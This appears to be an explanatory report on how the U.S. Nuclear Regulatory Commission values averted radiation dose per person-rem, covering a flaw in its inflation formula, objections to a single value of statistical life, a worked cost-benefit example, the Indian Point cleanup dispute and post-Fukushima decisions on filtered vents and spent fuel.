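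The NRC works through an example for mid-2016. The price index averaged 238.27 over the preceding year, 0.65 percent above its 2014 level. Median weekly earnings averaged $820.50 over four quarters, 3.73 percent above $791.

$5,200 × 1.0065 × 1.0373^0.5 = $5,330, which rounds to $5,300

The NRC calls the earnings term "real income growth", meaning growth after inflation, but the data series it specifies is not adjusted for inflation. The series' full title, given in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, describes it as "median usual weekly nominal earnings", meaning earnings in each year's dollars. The Bureau publishes a separate series for real earnings, which can move in the opposite direction. Between 1979 and 1984, nominal median earnings rose 35 percent, from $241 to $326 a week, while real earnings fell 5 percent.

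The formula counts some inflation twice if it uses nominal earnings. If prices have grown by a factor of *P* since 2014 and real earnings by a factor of *R*, nominal earnings have grown by *P* × *R*. The formula then multiplies $5,200 by *P* × (*P* × *R*)^0.5. The correct multiplier is *P* × *R*^0.5, so the result is too high by a factor of *P*^0.5.

In 2016 this made no difference, because prices had barely risen since 2014. The corrected result is $5,310, which also rounds to $5,300. Inflation has been much higher since, and the gap is now large:

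| Period | Price index | Weekly earnings | Factor with nominal earnings | Factor with real earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 (the NRC's example) | 238.3 | $820.50 | $5,300 | $5,300 |
| 2025 | 321.9 | $1,204 | $8,700 | $7,500 |
| Autumn 2026 | 337.5 | $1,232 | $9,300 | $7,700 |

The 2025 row uses annual averages of Bureau of Labor Statistics data, with earnings taken from *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The last row combines the Bureau's October price index with third-quarter earnings, so it is more provisional than a full-year average.

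The NRC's published value for 2025 is $7,300, which is $1,400 below the result of the formula as written but only $200 below the result of the corrected formula. The staff have probably been using real earnings in practice, and slightly older data could explain the remaining $200. An outside analyst who followed the NRC's written instructions would overstate the 2025 value of a person-rem by $1,200 relative to the corrected formula, more than the $1,000 change that would prompt the agency to revise its guidance.

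Using nominal earnings can be misleading, as the latest figures show. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers Third Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that earnings rose 1.5 percent over the year while prices rose 3.5 percent. Workers could buy about 2 percent less with their pay, so their willingness to pay for safety should have fallen slightly in real terms. The formula would raise the factor by 4.3 percent with nominal earnings, which is faster than inflation, and by 2.5 percent with real earnings.

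### Objections to using one VSL for everyone

The NRC applies the same $9.0 million to every expected death, regardless of the person's age, income, or length of illness. Economists have challenged each of these choices.

Many radiation-induced cancers appear late in life, while the VSL is based on the choices of workers who are about 40 on average. Someone who dies of cancer at 75 loses far fewer years than a worker who dies in an accident at 40. Some agencies therefore value years of life instead of deaths. The Food and Drug Administration does so when it knows the ages of the people at risk, and its analyses have used values from $100,000 to $532,000 per year of life.

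The draft would have valued nonfatal cancers by the QALYs lost and fatal cancers by the number of deaths, then added the two. Using QALYs for fatal cancers as well could change the conversion factor substantially. If the average fatal cancer meant a loss of 15 QALYs, an illustrative number, the draft appendix's $270,000 per QALY would put the loss at about $4.1 million and the factor at $2,300, below the bottom of the NRC's range.

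The case for keeping a single VSL is that nobody has a reliable value for a year of life. The White House budget office concluded in 1996 that valuing years of life had theoretical advantages but that research had not settled how to estimate the value of a year. The draft appendix divides a VSL by the years a person has left, which only restates the VSL and assumes that every year is worth the same, but older people may value their remaining years more highly because they have fewer of them. The EPA's Science Advisory Board favored a single central estimate but recommended that the agency also show the ages of the people whose lives a rule would save. The NRC lets its analysts change the risk coefficient for a population with an unusual mix of ages but does not provide for a different VSL.

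People with more money pay more to reduce risk, and the NRC accepts this when it raises the factor as national earnings grow. But the same reasoning, applied consistently, would make a person-rem worth more near a wealthy town than near a poor one. A 2003 review of wage studies from several countries suggests how large the difference could be. It found VSLs from $200,000 to $69 million in 2000 dollars, though differences in method account for some of the spread.

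Federal agencies use a national average instead, which gives everyone's safety the same weight. The usual objection is that a poor community may have to pay, through its electricity bills, for more safety than its residents would choose to buy. This objection has some force when the people who benefit also bear the cost. But the people downwind of a reactor accident are often not the people who pay for the plant's electricity, which makes an average easier to defend.

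The third objection is that people may fear cancer more than the sudden accidents behind most wage-based VSLs. Cancer often involves long illness and painful treatment, so people might pay extra to avoid it. *Estimated Values of Avoiding Cancer Risks by Cancer Site and Population* describes economists' continuing debate over whether a VSL from labor markets needs a "cancer premium". Regulators normally apply the ordinary VSL. In 2011 the EPA's Science Advisory Board agreed that one value does not suit every context and supported work on guidance that would allow several.

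Delay, by contrast, would lower the value if people pay less to avoid a distant death than an immediate one. A worker killed in an accident dies at once, while a solid cancer typically appears ten years or more after the exposure that caused it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adjusted for this delay in a 2006 rule on a workplace carcinogen. The NRC's $5,200 includes neither a premium for dread nor a reduction for delay, and the two omissions at least partly offset each other. The draft appendix assumes a delay of 13.6 years. Discounting over that period at 3 percent a year would cut the value by a third, and a cancer premium of about 50 percent would restore it. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the premium would have to be about 150 percent.

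## How averted dose is weighed against the cost of a safety upgrade

To convert a value per person-rem into a benefit in dollars, an analyst needs to know how much dose an upgrade would avert. For most reactor upgrades, that depends on how likely a severe accident is with and without the upgrade, and on how much dose the accident would cause.

NRC staff use two guidance documents. The regulatory analysis guidelines, NUREG/BR-0058, contain the policy. The agency first issued them in 1983 and last completed a revision in 2004. A 1997 handbook, NUREG/BR-0184, provides data and methods. The agency began doing regulatory analyses voluntarily in 1976, according to *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a later revision of the guidelines that the staff have since withdrawn.

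### From accident frequency to dollars

The calculation starts with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage a reactor's core. The model estimates the yearly frequency of each kind of accident. The analyst runs it with and without the upgrade and takes the difference. Suppose an upgrade lowers the frequency of a severe accident from 3 in 100,000 a year to 2 in 100,000. If 100 reactors made the same improvement, together they would have one fewer severe accident every thousand years on average.

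The analyst then estimates the dose if the accident happens. License renewal applicants use MACCS2, a computer program that the NRC developed in the early 1990s. Lyman (2016), in *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC*, explains that it models the pattern of fallout, the dose people receive while they evacuate or shelter, and the later dose from contaminated ground. The renewal analyses count the people within 50 miles of the plant. Suppose the accident would give them a collective dose of 1 million person-rem:

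1. The dose averted is 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 person-rem a year.
2. At $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit is 10 × $5,200 = $52,000 a year, in 2014 dollars.

The 10 person-rem is an average of very uneven outcomes. In almost every year the upgrade averts no dose, but in an extremely rare year it averts a million person-rem, or about 580 expected cancer deaths.

### Discounting over the plant's remaining life

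A renewed license usually runs for 20 years. Adding up $52,000 a year over that time gives $1.04 million, but the NRC discounts later years to find the present value. Because an accident could happen at any moment, analysts can discount continuously:

present value = yearly benefit × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ *r*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *T* is the number of years left. Over 20 years, the yearly benefit is multiplied by 10.8 at a 7 percent rate and by 15.0 at 3 percent. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance uses both rates. The 7 percent rate approximates the return on private investment, and the 3 percent rate how people trade present against future consumption.

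| Conversion factor | Yearly benefit | Present value at 7% | Present value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $300,000 |
| $5,200 (2014 dollars) | $52,000 | $560,000 | $780,000 |
| $7,300 (2025 dollars) | $73,000 | $790,000 | $1,100,000 |

Using a discount rate of 3 percent instead of 7 percent raises the benefit by 40 percent. The benefit is also smaller if the plant has fewer years left to run. At $5,200 per person-rem and a 7 percent discount rate, it falls from $560,000 with 20 years left to about $370,000 with 10, even though the upgrade improves safety by the same amount in each year of operation.

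### Property, cleanup, lost power and worker dose

The analyst then adds the other losses from the accident. It would damage property around the plant, the owner would have to clean up the site, and utilities would have to buy electricity from elsewhere. Workers would also receive a dose during the accident and the cleanup.

Offsite property can easily be the largest of these losses. In an analysis for Indian Point, a two-reactor plant north of New York City, its owner Entergy valued property and lost business within 50 miles at $247,000 per person in 2005 dollars. At that rate, permanently abandoning an area where 40,000 people live would cost about $10 billion.

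The table extends the example with round, illustrative numbers: $10 billion for offsite property, $3 billion for site cleanup and replacement power together, and 20,000 person-rem of worker dose. Each loss is a present value at the time of the accident.

| Loss | If the accident happens | Averted per year | Present value at 7% | Present value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dose | $5.2 billion | $52,000 | $560,000 | $780,000 |
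| Offsite property | $10 billion | $100,000 | $1,080,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Site cleanup and replacement power | $3 billion | $30,000 | $320,000 | $450,000 |
| Worker dose | $104 million | $1,040 | $11,000 | $16,000 |
| Total | $18.3 billion | $183,040 | $1.97 million | $2.75 million |

The dose to the public, the only loss in the original calculation, now makes up less than a third of the benefit.

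### The cost side

Suppose the equipment costs $1.2 million to buy and install and $20,000 a year to maintain. Over 20 years, discounted at 7 percent, maintenance adds $215,000. The total also includes the NRC's own staff time, valued at an hourly rate the NRC publishes for these analyses, which was $124 in 2014 and $164 in 2025. At the 2014 rate, 500 hours of staff work would have added $62,000.

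The workers who install the equipment may also receive a dose. If they receive 10 person-rem in total, the analyst subtracts $52,000 from the benefit or adds it to the cost. This offsets a full year of averted public dose because the installation dose is certain and immediate, while the accident is very unlikely.

The total cost is about $1.53 million, so the upgrade has a net benefit of roughly $440,000 at a 7 percent discount rate, though the value of the averted public dose alone would not have justified it.

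The cost of replacement power can count both for and against an upgrade. An upgrade makes a long outage after an accident less likely, but the plant may have to shut down while workers install the equipment. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses one extra day and substitute electricity costs $30 more per megawatt-hour, the added cost is $720,000. That would eliminate the net benefit, so the owner would do much better to wait for a scheduled refueling outage.

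### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time in the example gives these totals, all at 7 percent except where the table specifies 3 percent:

| Change | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $1.97 million |
| Conversion factor of $2,000 instead of $5,200 | $1.62 million |
| Discount rate of 3% | $2.75 million |
| 10 years of operation left instead of 20 | $1.32 million |
| Offsite property losses of $20 billion instead of $10 billion | $3.05 million |
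| Accident frequency falls by 3 in 100,000 a year | $5.91 million |
| Accident frequency falls by 1 in 1,000,000 a year | $0.20 million |

The accident frequency matters most because it multiplies every kind of loss, and the estimate could plausibly be several times too high or too low, since such accidents have hardly ever happened. The conversion factor multiplies only dose, so going back to $2,000 would cut the value of dose by more than 60 percent but the total by only 18 percent. In this example, the upgrade would still be worth its cost. The conversion factor would matter more at a plant where an accident would expose many people but do little damage to property.

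### The order of the backfit tests

If the NRC wanted to impose this upgrade on an existing plant as a backfit, its staff would first have to show that the upgrade substantially increases protection. The comparison with cost would become decisive only after they had shown this.

Before doing a full cost-benefit analysis of a measure to reduce the risk of reactor accidents, the staff screen it with a safety goal evaluation. They look mainly at how much the measure would lower the frequency of core damage and how likely the containment, the structure around the reactor that holds in radioactive material, would be to fail. The screening does not use the conversion factor, so raising the factor from $2,000 to $5,200 did not help proposals whose safety benefit the staff consider less than substantial.

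The order saves work because the staff do not have to price an upgrade that would make little difference to safety. It also protects owners from a long series of small changes, each of which might be worth its cost. But several minor improvements could together reduce risk substantially, and each could still fail if the staff consider it alone.

The NRC applies similar protections to reactor designs it has already certified and to some facilities that handle nuclear materials. The NRC says the conditions for new reactors differ in some respects from those for older plants.

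### Severe accident alternatives since the Limerick ruling

The NRC also compares the costs and benefits of upgrades when it licenses a plant, under a different statute, the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action, and the alternatives to it, before they decide. In 1989, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, brought severe accidents into these reviews when it held in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* that the alternatives must include changes to a reactor's design.

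The idea had precedents at the NRC. After the Three Mile Island accident, the agency required certain applicants to look for practical improvements in the systems that remove heat from the core and containment. In 1985, analysts compared the costs and benefits of 80 possible improvements to General Electric's advanced boiling water reactor, valuing averted dose at $1,000 per person-rem. After *Limerick*, the NRC staff did similar reviews of individual plants, including Watts Bar in Tennessee.

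The staff now review "severe accident mitigation alternatives" when an owner applies to renew a license, unless they have already done so for that site. For a new reactor, they consider changes to the design. Each analysis follows the method in the worked example:

1. The applicant divides possible accidents into release categories, according to how much radioactive material escapes and when.
2. For each category, MACCS2 estimates the population dose and the offsite economic loss.
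3. The applicant multiplies both by the category's yearly frequency and adds up the results, which gives a yearly dose risk and a yearly economic risk for the plant.
4. The applicant estimates how much each option would reduce those risks, converts the reduction to a present value, and compares it with the option's cost.

An option that costs more than its estimated benefit still gets a second look, with better estimates, if the cost is within a factor of about two to five of the benefit. In the worked example, a $4 million upgrade would get a second look. This is mainly because accident frequency is uncertain. Analysts usually start from an average estimate and then check the 95th percentile, a value that they think the true frequency has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. *Updated Response to Request for Additional Information* (Vitale, 2017), by Entergy's site vice president at Indian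 Point, quotes an NRC review in which moving to the 95th percentile raised the estimate for the LaSalle plant in Illinois by 214 percent. An option that costs three times its average benefit could therefore be worth buying if the true frequency is near the top of the range.

A favorable result does not oblige the owner to install anything. In a June 2016 order that Vitale cites, the Commission observed that no statute or regulation required it to impose a specific alternative as a condition of Indian Point's renewal. Renewal reviews concern the management of aging equipment, so the NRC considers other upgrades through its ordinary procedures for operating plants. Under those procedures, an upgrade that the NRC wants to impose generally has to pass the backfit tests. Lyman, the nuclear power safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the NRC has generally refused to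 set strict quality standards for the analyses or to require that their results hold up when uncertain inputs change.

Analysts also value each upgrade as if the owner would adopt no other, so adding up the values overstates what the upgrades would achieve together. Suppose a plant has an accident frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year, and either of two upgrades would halve it. Each is worth $560,000 in averted public dose if the owner installs it alone. Once the owner has installed one, the other lowers the frequency by only 0.5 in 100,000 a year and is worth $280,000. An owner may therefore have good reason to reject some upgrades that look worthwhile individually.

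### The dispute over cleanup at Indian Point

The most consequential challenge to one of these analyses concerned the cost of cleaning up after an accident. Entergy had applied to run Indian Point's two reactors for another 20 years. For the cost and duration of decontamination, it used MACCS2's default values, adjusted for inflation, as every other renewal applicant had done.

New York's attorney general argued that these values were unrealistic for the area around New York City. His team traced the cost figures to an unpublished 1984 report by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories. Neither Entergy nor the NRC staff could find a copy. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, an NRC panel of administrative judges, still accepted the analysis in November 2013.

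The State of New York's *Petition for Review of Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Decision LBP-13-13* (2014) asked the Commissioners to reverse the Board's ruling. The state argued that population was the only site-specific input the Board had relied on, and that cost estimates from available data were always higher than the defaults. The Board also did not discuss a 1990 study, commissioned by the NRC, of what a severe accident at Indian Point itself would cost. The state further argued that the Board was wrong to ignore the Fukushima cleanup, because Fukushima was within the range of accidents that Entergy had modeled.

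The NRC staff's lawyers defended the Board's decision in *NRC Staff's Answer to State of New York Petition for Review* (Turk and Harris, 2014). They argued that the cleanup times had an established technical basis, that New York's alternative costs were unsuitable for this kind of analysis, and that the loss of a 30-year-old source did not make the results unreliable.

The Commissioners sided with New York on May 4, 2016, in decision CLI-16-07. Utility Dive reports that they were unanimous and found that the staff's analysis violated the National Environmental Policy Act. They ordered the staff to test how much the cleanup assumptions mattered, but did not choose new central estimates. The test had to use the highest values MACCS2 would accept for heavy decontamination, meaning cleanup that reduces the dose by a factor of 15. Those values were 365 days and $100,000 per person.

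Entergy ran the tests for the staff. It also corrected its property values, which it had left in 1997 dollars although the analysis used 2005 dollars. That correction alone raised the yearly economic risk by 9 to 10 percent. With both the correction and the longer, costlier cleanup, Vitale reports, economic risk was 126 to 133 percent higher than in the original analysis, while dose risk was only 11 to 12 percent higher.

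In the worked example, increases of that size would raise the total benefit from $1.97 million to about $3.4 million. This gain is roughly four times the gain from raising the conversion factor from $2,000 to $5,200. The NRC had spent years revising the conversion factor while applicants relied on cleanup figures whose source nobody could produce.

Entergy nevertheless found no additional options worth their cost. This is weaker evidence for the original analysis than it appears, because two other changes lowered the estimated benefits. One was that Entergy replaced the 20-year renewal period with periods of 11 and 10 years, because it had agreed with New York and the environmental group Riverkeeper in January 2017 to close the reactors early. At a 7 percent discount rate, that change alone lowers the present value by about 30 percent. If offsite losses made up half of an option's benefit,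 more than doubling them and also shortening the period would raise the total benefit by only about 10 to 18 percent.

Entergy also left out the allowance for uncertainty in accident frequency when it tested the highest cleanup values. Its 2009 analysis had used that allowance to identify more worthwhile options. The company argued that the two were separate sensitivity tests and that NRC staff had accepted the same approach at LaSalle. Testing them separately is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of cleanup costs, but it doesn't show what happens if cleanup is expensive and accidents are also more frequent than the average estimate.

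However, some of Entergy's assumptions raised the estimated benefit of some options the plant had not yet carried out. The analysis did not count equipment the plant had added after Fukushima, or the four options it had already carried out from a list of 22 potentially worthwhile ones.

The closure agreement ended the case before anyone ruled on the new results. The Board dismissed the remaining challenges in March 2017. The staff included the tests in the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* (2018) and concluded that early closure changed only one of their findings, which was about contaminated groundwater.

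### Guidance and White House review in 2026

The 2004 guidelines and the 1997 handbook appear to remain in force, with the newer conversion factor replacing $2,000, because the staff withdrew the revision that would have combined them. The White House budget office's short-lived 2023 guidance used a standard discount rate of 2 percent, which would make the averted public dose in the worked example worth about $860,000. With the 2003 guidance restored, the rates are again 3 and 7 percent. At least one appendix to the withdrawn revision, the NRC's guidance on cost estimates, already cited the 2003 version.

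The White House's authority over these analyses has also changed. In 1981 President Reagan ordered executive agencies not to regulate unless the benefits to society exceeded the costs, and in 1993 President Clinton replaced his order with Executive Order 12866. Neither order bound the NRC, an independent agency, but the Commission voluntarily followed much of both. The NRC still described its compliance as voluntary on a web page last reviewed in March 2026.

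That description is out of date. In February 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended Executive Order 12866 to independent agencies. The NRC must now submit significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the budget office that reviews regulations, before publishing them. A rule can count as significant if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or if it raises new legal or policy issues. The NRC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* records the office's decisions on individual rules. For example, the office classed a proposed framework for fusion energy as significant, but not a proposal to streamline licensing hearings.

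The review covers rules, not orders to individual plants, and the president cannot use it to override the Atomic Energy Act's requirement of adequate protection. For upgrades beyond adequate protection, however, benefits that exceed the costs may no longer be enough, because another 2025 executive order requires agencies to identify existing regulations to offset any new rule that raises costs. Apart from the annual fee schedule, every rule in the NRC's 2026 plan is deregulatory. When a deregulatory rule would allow more exposure, analysts use the same conversion factor but count the added dose as a cost and the industry's savings as the benefit.

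## How the test was applied to filtered vents and spent fuel after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, NRC staff applied this method to two proposals that would have affected many reactors. One would have put filters on the emergency vents of 31 reactors. The other would have moved older spent fuel out of cooling pools and into dry casks sooner than owners planned. In the staff's main estimates, the costs of each proposal exceeded its benefits. The staff recommended the filters anyway but not the fuel transfer, and the Commission required neither.

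### Why the vents mattered

The 31 reactors are boiling water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments, similar to the reactors that melted down in Japan. These containments are small, so steam and hydrogen from a damaged core can raise the pressure until the structure fails. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent. At Fukushima they could not get the vents to work properly, and hydrogen explosions destroyed three reactor buildings.

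In March 2012 the NRC ordered the 31 reactors to install more reliable vents. It classed the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not consider their cost. The order was meant to prevent core damage, and it did not require the vents to survive the conditions that follow such damage. Opening a vent after the core has melted also releases radioactive material.

In November 2012, in the paper SECY-12-0157, the staff asked the Commissioners whether to go further. One option was a "severe accident capable" vent, built to withstand the heat, pressure and radiation from a melted core, which would cost about $2 million per reactor. Another was the same vent with a filter, at about $15 million. The industry preferred to let each plant work out its own filtering strategy, which could rely on the plant's existing water sprays and pools.

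### The calculation for one reactor

The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, an enclosure to that paper, gives the figures. The staff assumed that each reactor has a 2 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident in which a better vent would help. The staff and Sandia National Laboratories simulated a long loss of electrical power at a representative plant. In one simulation, the containment burst, and the release exposed people within 50 miles to a total of 310,000 person-rem, contaminated 72 square kilometers, and caused $850 million in property damage.

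The staff then weighted the possible accident sequences by their probability. On average, the public would receive 10.2 person-rem per reactor per year with the vents already on order, 5.9 with severe accident vents and 2.0 with filtered vents. Filtered vents would avert 8.2 person-rem a year compared with the vents already on order. Averting that dose is worth $290,000 per reactor, at $2,000 per person-rem, a 3 percent discount rate and 25 years of remaining operation.

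| Per reactor | Severe accident vents | Filtered vents |
|---|---|---|
| Public dose averted | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Worker dose averted | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Offsite property | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Onsite property | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $777,000 | $1.34 million |
| Total cost | $2.03 million | $16.1 million |
| Shortfall | $1.25 million | $14.8 million |

The filtered vents cost 12 times their estimated benefit. The ratio is even higher for the filter itself, because the severe accident vent provides more than half of the benefit without it. Adding the filter costs another $14.1 million and increases the estimated benefit by $562,000, a ratio of 25 to 1.

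These are best estimates of very uncertain quantities, so the staff tested more pessimistic assumptions. First they assumed that accidents were ten times as frequent. Then they modeled a much larger release, in which the plant's own water pools and sprays capture little of the radioactive material. In that case a filter averts nearly 4 million person-rem, and the economic loss from the accident is $33 billion.

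### Whether $5,200 would have justified the filters

The staff repeated the calculation at $4,000 per person-rem. The table also shows results at $5,200, without adjusting for two years of inflation. Its large-release figures are sums of benefits that the staff estimated separately, based on the staff's assumption that the filter prevents the whole $33 billion loss.

| Benefit of filtered vents per reactor (cost: $16.1 million) | At $2,000 | At $4,000 | At $5,200 |
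|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $1.3 million | $1.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Accidents ten times as frequent | $13.4 million | $16.5 million | $18.3 million |
| Large release, at the best-estimate frequency | $14.8 million | $17.7 million | $19.4 million |

Under the best estimate, the new factor makes almost no difference. A person-rem would have to be worth about $98,000 for the filtered vents to repay their cost, partly because reducing dose to the public and workers accounts for less than a quarter of the benefit.

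Under either pessimistic assumption, the result depends on the factor. The filtered vents justify their cost at any value above about $3,800 if accidents are ten times as frequent, and above about $2,900 if the release is large. The $4,000 run already reversed the result in both cases, so the Commissioners would have learned little new from a run at $5,200.

Even if filtered vents had a positive net benefit, vents without filters could still be the better choice. If accidents are ten times as frequent and a person-rem is worth $5,200, the net benefit is $2.2 million for filtered vents and $8.3 million for severe accident vents without filters. The cost of a filtered system was also disputed, and some of those the staff consulted put it at $30 million to $45 million, which is more than the benefit in any of these cases.

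### Why the staff recommended filters anyway

The staff conceded that the quantified benefits did not justify either kind of vent. They recommended filters because of benefits they could not put in dollars, chiefly "defense in depth", the principle that a plant should have several barriers against a release in case one fails. An earlier NRC study of a plant with a Mark I containment had estimated about a 75 percent chance that the containment would fail after core damage. The agency had tolerated this partly because these reactors have many ways of getting water to the core, which makes core damage less likely. A long power failure can disable many of those systems together, as it did at Fukushima, and the plant then depends on the containment, its weakest barrier.

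A filter would also make an accident easier to manage. Operators would be more willing to open a vent if they knew the filter would trap most of the radioactive material, and venting lowers the pressure, which makes it easier to pump in cooling water. Fewer people might have to evacuate, and more evacuees could return home. Most countries with these containments already required filters or planned to.

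The staff also listed losses that the calculation missed. The calculation did not cover simultaneous accidents at several reactors on one site, although three melted down at Fukushima. Japan also shut down undamaged reactors elsewhere, and the main estimate left out the cost of such shutdowns.

Some of these arguments are strong, but the staff counted several of them more than once. Defense in depth, "independence of barriers" and part of the uncertainty argument all describe the same weakness in the containment. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* puts the cost of filtered vents at all 31 reactors at $520 million to $670 million and the quantified benefit at $42 million to $87 million. To justify the filters, the unpriced benefits might therefore have needed to be worth as much as $630 million. The staff gave each of these benefits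 a "high value" and concluded that the filters were worth their cost, but did not estimate what any one of them was worth.

### The vote and the order

In March 2013, the Commission decided to require severe accident vents but not filters. *US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents* (Daly, 2013) reports that utilities had called the filters unnecessary and expensive. Accounts of the vote differ. SEJ's *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents* reports a 3 to 2 vote, while *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, published by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear, lists Chairman Allison Macfarlane as the only Commissioner who supported an order for filters. The two accounts may refer to votes on different questions, because the Commission also started a rulemaking on other ways to reduce releases.

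The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013) gives different legal justifications for the two functions of the new vents. Preventing core damage remained a matter of adequate protection. The ability to keep working after core damage was "a cost-justified substantial safety improvement", although its quantified benefit was only 38 percent of its cost. The Commission thus treated unpriced benefits as enough to cover a shortfall of $1.25 million per reactor, but not one of $14.8 million.

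This fits the NRC's stated practice of giving more weight to other considerations when costs and benefits are within about a factor of five. Severe accident vents cost 2.6 times their benefit, within that range, while filtered vents cost 12 times theirs. At $5,200 per person-rem the ratios would have been 2.0 and 8.8, so only the severe accident vents would still have been within the range. The NRC said in 2022 that it would not revisit its post-Fukushima decisions, partly because the staff had already tested $4,000 per person-rem, and that argument is valid for the vents.

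### How the staff came to drop the filters

In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2013) said the staff would consider filters again in the rulemaking, alongside an approach that used a plant's existing systems to achieve a similar reduction in releases. The agency's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had endorsed that approach.

Two years later the staff no longer supported filters. Satorius (2015), the NRC's executive director for operations, reported the change to the Commissioners in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*. The staff had replaced their general estimate of accident frequency with a model that traced individual sequences of failures, and the model gave a lower frequency of core damage from a long power loss. They had also found that pumping in water from outside would keep molten fuel from melting through the containment wall. A filter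 does little if the fuel melts through, because the release bypasses it.

The staff compared the remaining risk with the NRC's safety goals. Without a filter, an individual's risk of fatal cancer was more than ten times lower than the goal, and it stayed below the goal even when the staff assumed that nobody evacuated. The staff concluded that filters would not substantially increase protection. The proposal therefore failed the first backfit test, which does not use the conversion factor.

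Measuring individual risk does not account for how many people an accident displaces, which is an important limitation here. Satorius acknowledged that filters would reduce both the area too contaminated to live in and the number of people under long-term restrictions. Regulators in most other countries seemed to consider such reductions reason enough to require filters. The NRC staff multiplied the reductions by the low probability of an accident and found too little benefit. The agency then abandoned the whole rulemaking, as Beyond Nuclear's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015) reports.

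### The proposal to move spent fuel sooner

Spent fuel gives off heat for years after it leaves the reactor, so plants first store it under water. As American pools filled up, owners packed the fuel more tightly. If a tightly packed pool lost its water, the fuel could overheat and its metal cladding could catch fire, releasing large amounts of cesium-137, which contaminates land for decades. Moving older fuel into dry casks, which need no pumps, leaves less cesium in the pool and more space for air or water to cool the remaining fuel.

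The NRC's *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* (2013), also known as COMSECY-13-0030, considered whether to require owners to move into casks, by 2019, all spent fuel that had cooled for more than five years. The staff's base case valued dose at $2,000 per person-rem and ignored consequences more than 50 miles from the plant. According to one Commissioner's vote in the NRC's *Response Sheet*, the staff found that each reactor would need 10 to 15 additional casks, which would cost more than the transfer was worth given the low probability of a fire.

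Some of the staff's assumptions favored the transfer. According to an NRC summary of the two cases, the staff assumed that emergency measures to cool the fuel would fail in a tightly packed pool but succeed in a less crowded one. Members of the advisory committee questioned this assumption because it credits the transfer with some of the benefit of the emergency measures. In both cases, the staff also left out any benefit from the equipment that plants had to add after Fukushima.

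Other assumptions also weakened the case for the transfer. In her voting comments, Macfarlane objected that the staff had considered only earthquakes as a cause of a fire, and she called for a broader study of what could drain a pool. She had criticized long-term pool storage in a 2003 paper, before she joined the Commission. According to ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Vol. 7 No. 21*, she and Commissioner William Magwood also pointed to the staff's estimate that a fire could make 9,400 square miles uninhabitable and displace 4.1 million people. The Commission nevertheless decided in 2014 that no further action was warranted.

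### Whether $5,200 would have changed the spent fuel decision

The staff again ran the calculation at $4,000 per person-rem. They also varied the population density and the standard for letting people return, and included consequences beyond 50 miles. Some combinations of these changes made the transfer worth its cost. Brian Wagner, an NRC staff member, formally refused to concur with the analysis. He complained that his colleagues had focused on the base case and "downplayed" the results that favored the transfer as combinations of high estimates. NIRS, an antinuclear group, quoted his objection in its appeal to the agency.

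The staff had a point, since several high estimates are less likely to all be right than any one of them alone. But two of the assumptions treated as high were reasonable central ones. Fallout can travel more than 50 miles from a plant, so counting the harm beyond that distance corrects an omission. And $4,000 per person-rem was lower than the value the NRC later adopted as its best estimate.

The factor affects only the value of dose, so raising it from $2,000 to $5,200 multiplies the total benefit by at most 2.6. Raising it from $4,000 to $5,200 increases the benefit by at most 30 percent, so a case that failed at $4,000 could pass at $5,200 only if its benefit at $4,000 already covered at least 77 percent of the cost.

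The staff had also concluded that the risk to individuals from pool fires was below the safety goals, so the transfer faced the same obstacle as the filters had in 2015. The NRC is probably right that using $5,200 would not have changed the outcome, but it would have made Wagner's objection harder to dismiss.

### The 50-mile boundary and other criticisms

The most prominent outside criticism came from Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel of Princeton, in the 2017 Science article *Nuclear Safety Regulation in the Post-Fukushima Era*. They noted that the NRC had put the average damage from a pool fire at $125 billion and the cost of the transfer at about $50 million per pool. Using their own simulations, Schoeppner and von Hippel estimated that a fire could cause about $2 trillion in damage and force millions of people to relocate for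 years.

Much of the difference comes from the 50-mile boundary. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,850 square miles, but the staff's own estimate of the uninhabitable area was 9,400 square miles, so some of that land must lie outside the boundary. Because wind carries fallout in particular directions, much more of the damage would probably lie outside. The staff used the same boundary for the filtered vents, but it matters less there because the simulated accident contaminated only 72 square kilometers.

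The staff answered that they had tested the boundary. At a meeting of the advisory committee, an NRC official described such tests as covering cases "beyond the current regulatory framework". This explains why the base case stopped at 50 miles, but it does not justify the rule, because a limit that suits smaller reactor accidents can leave out much of the harm from a pool fire.

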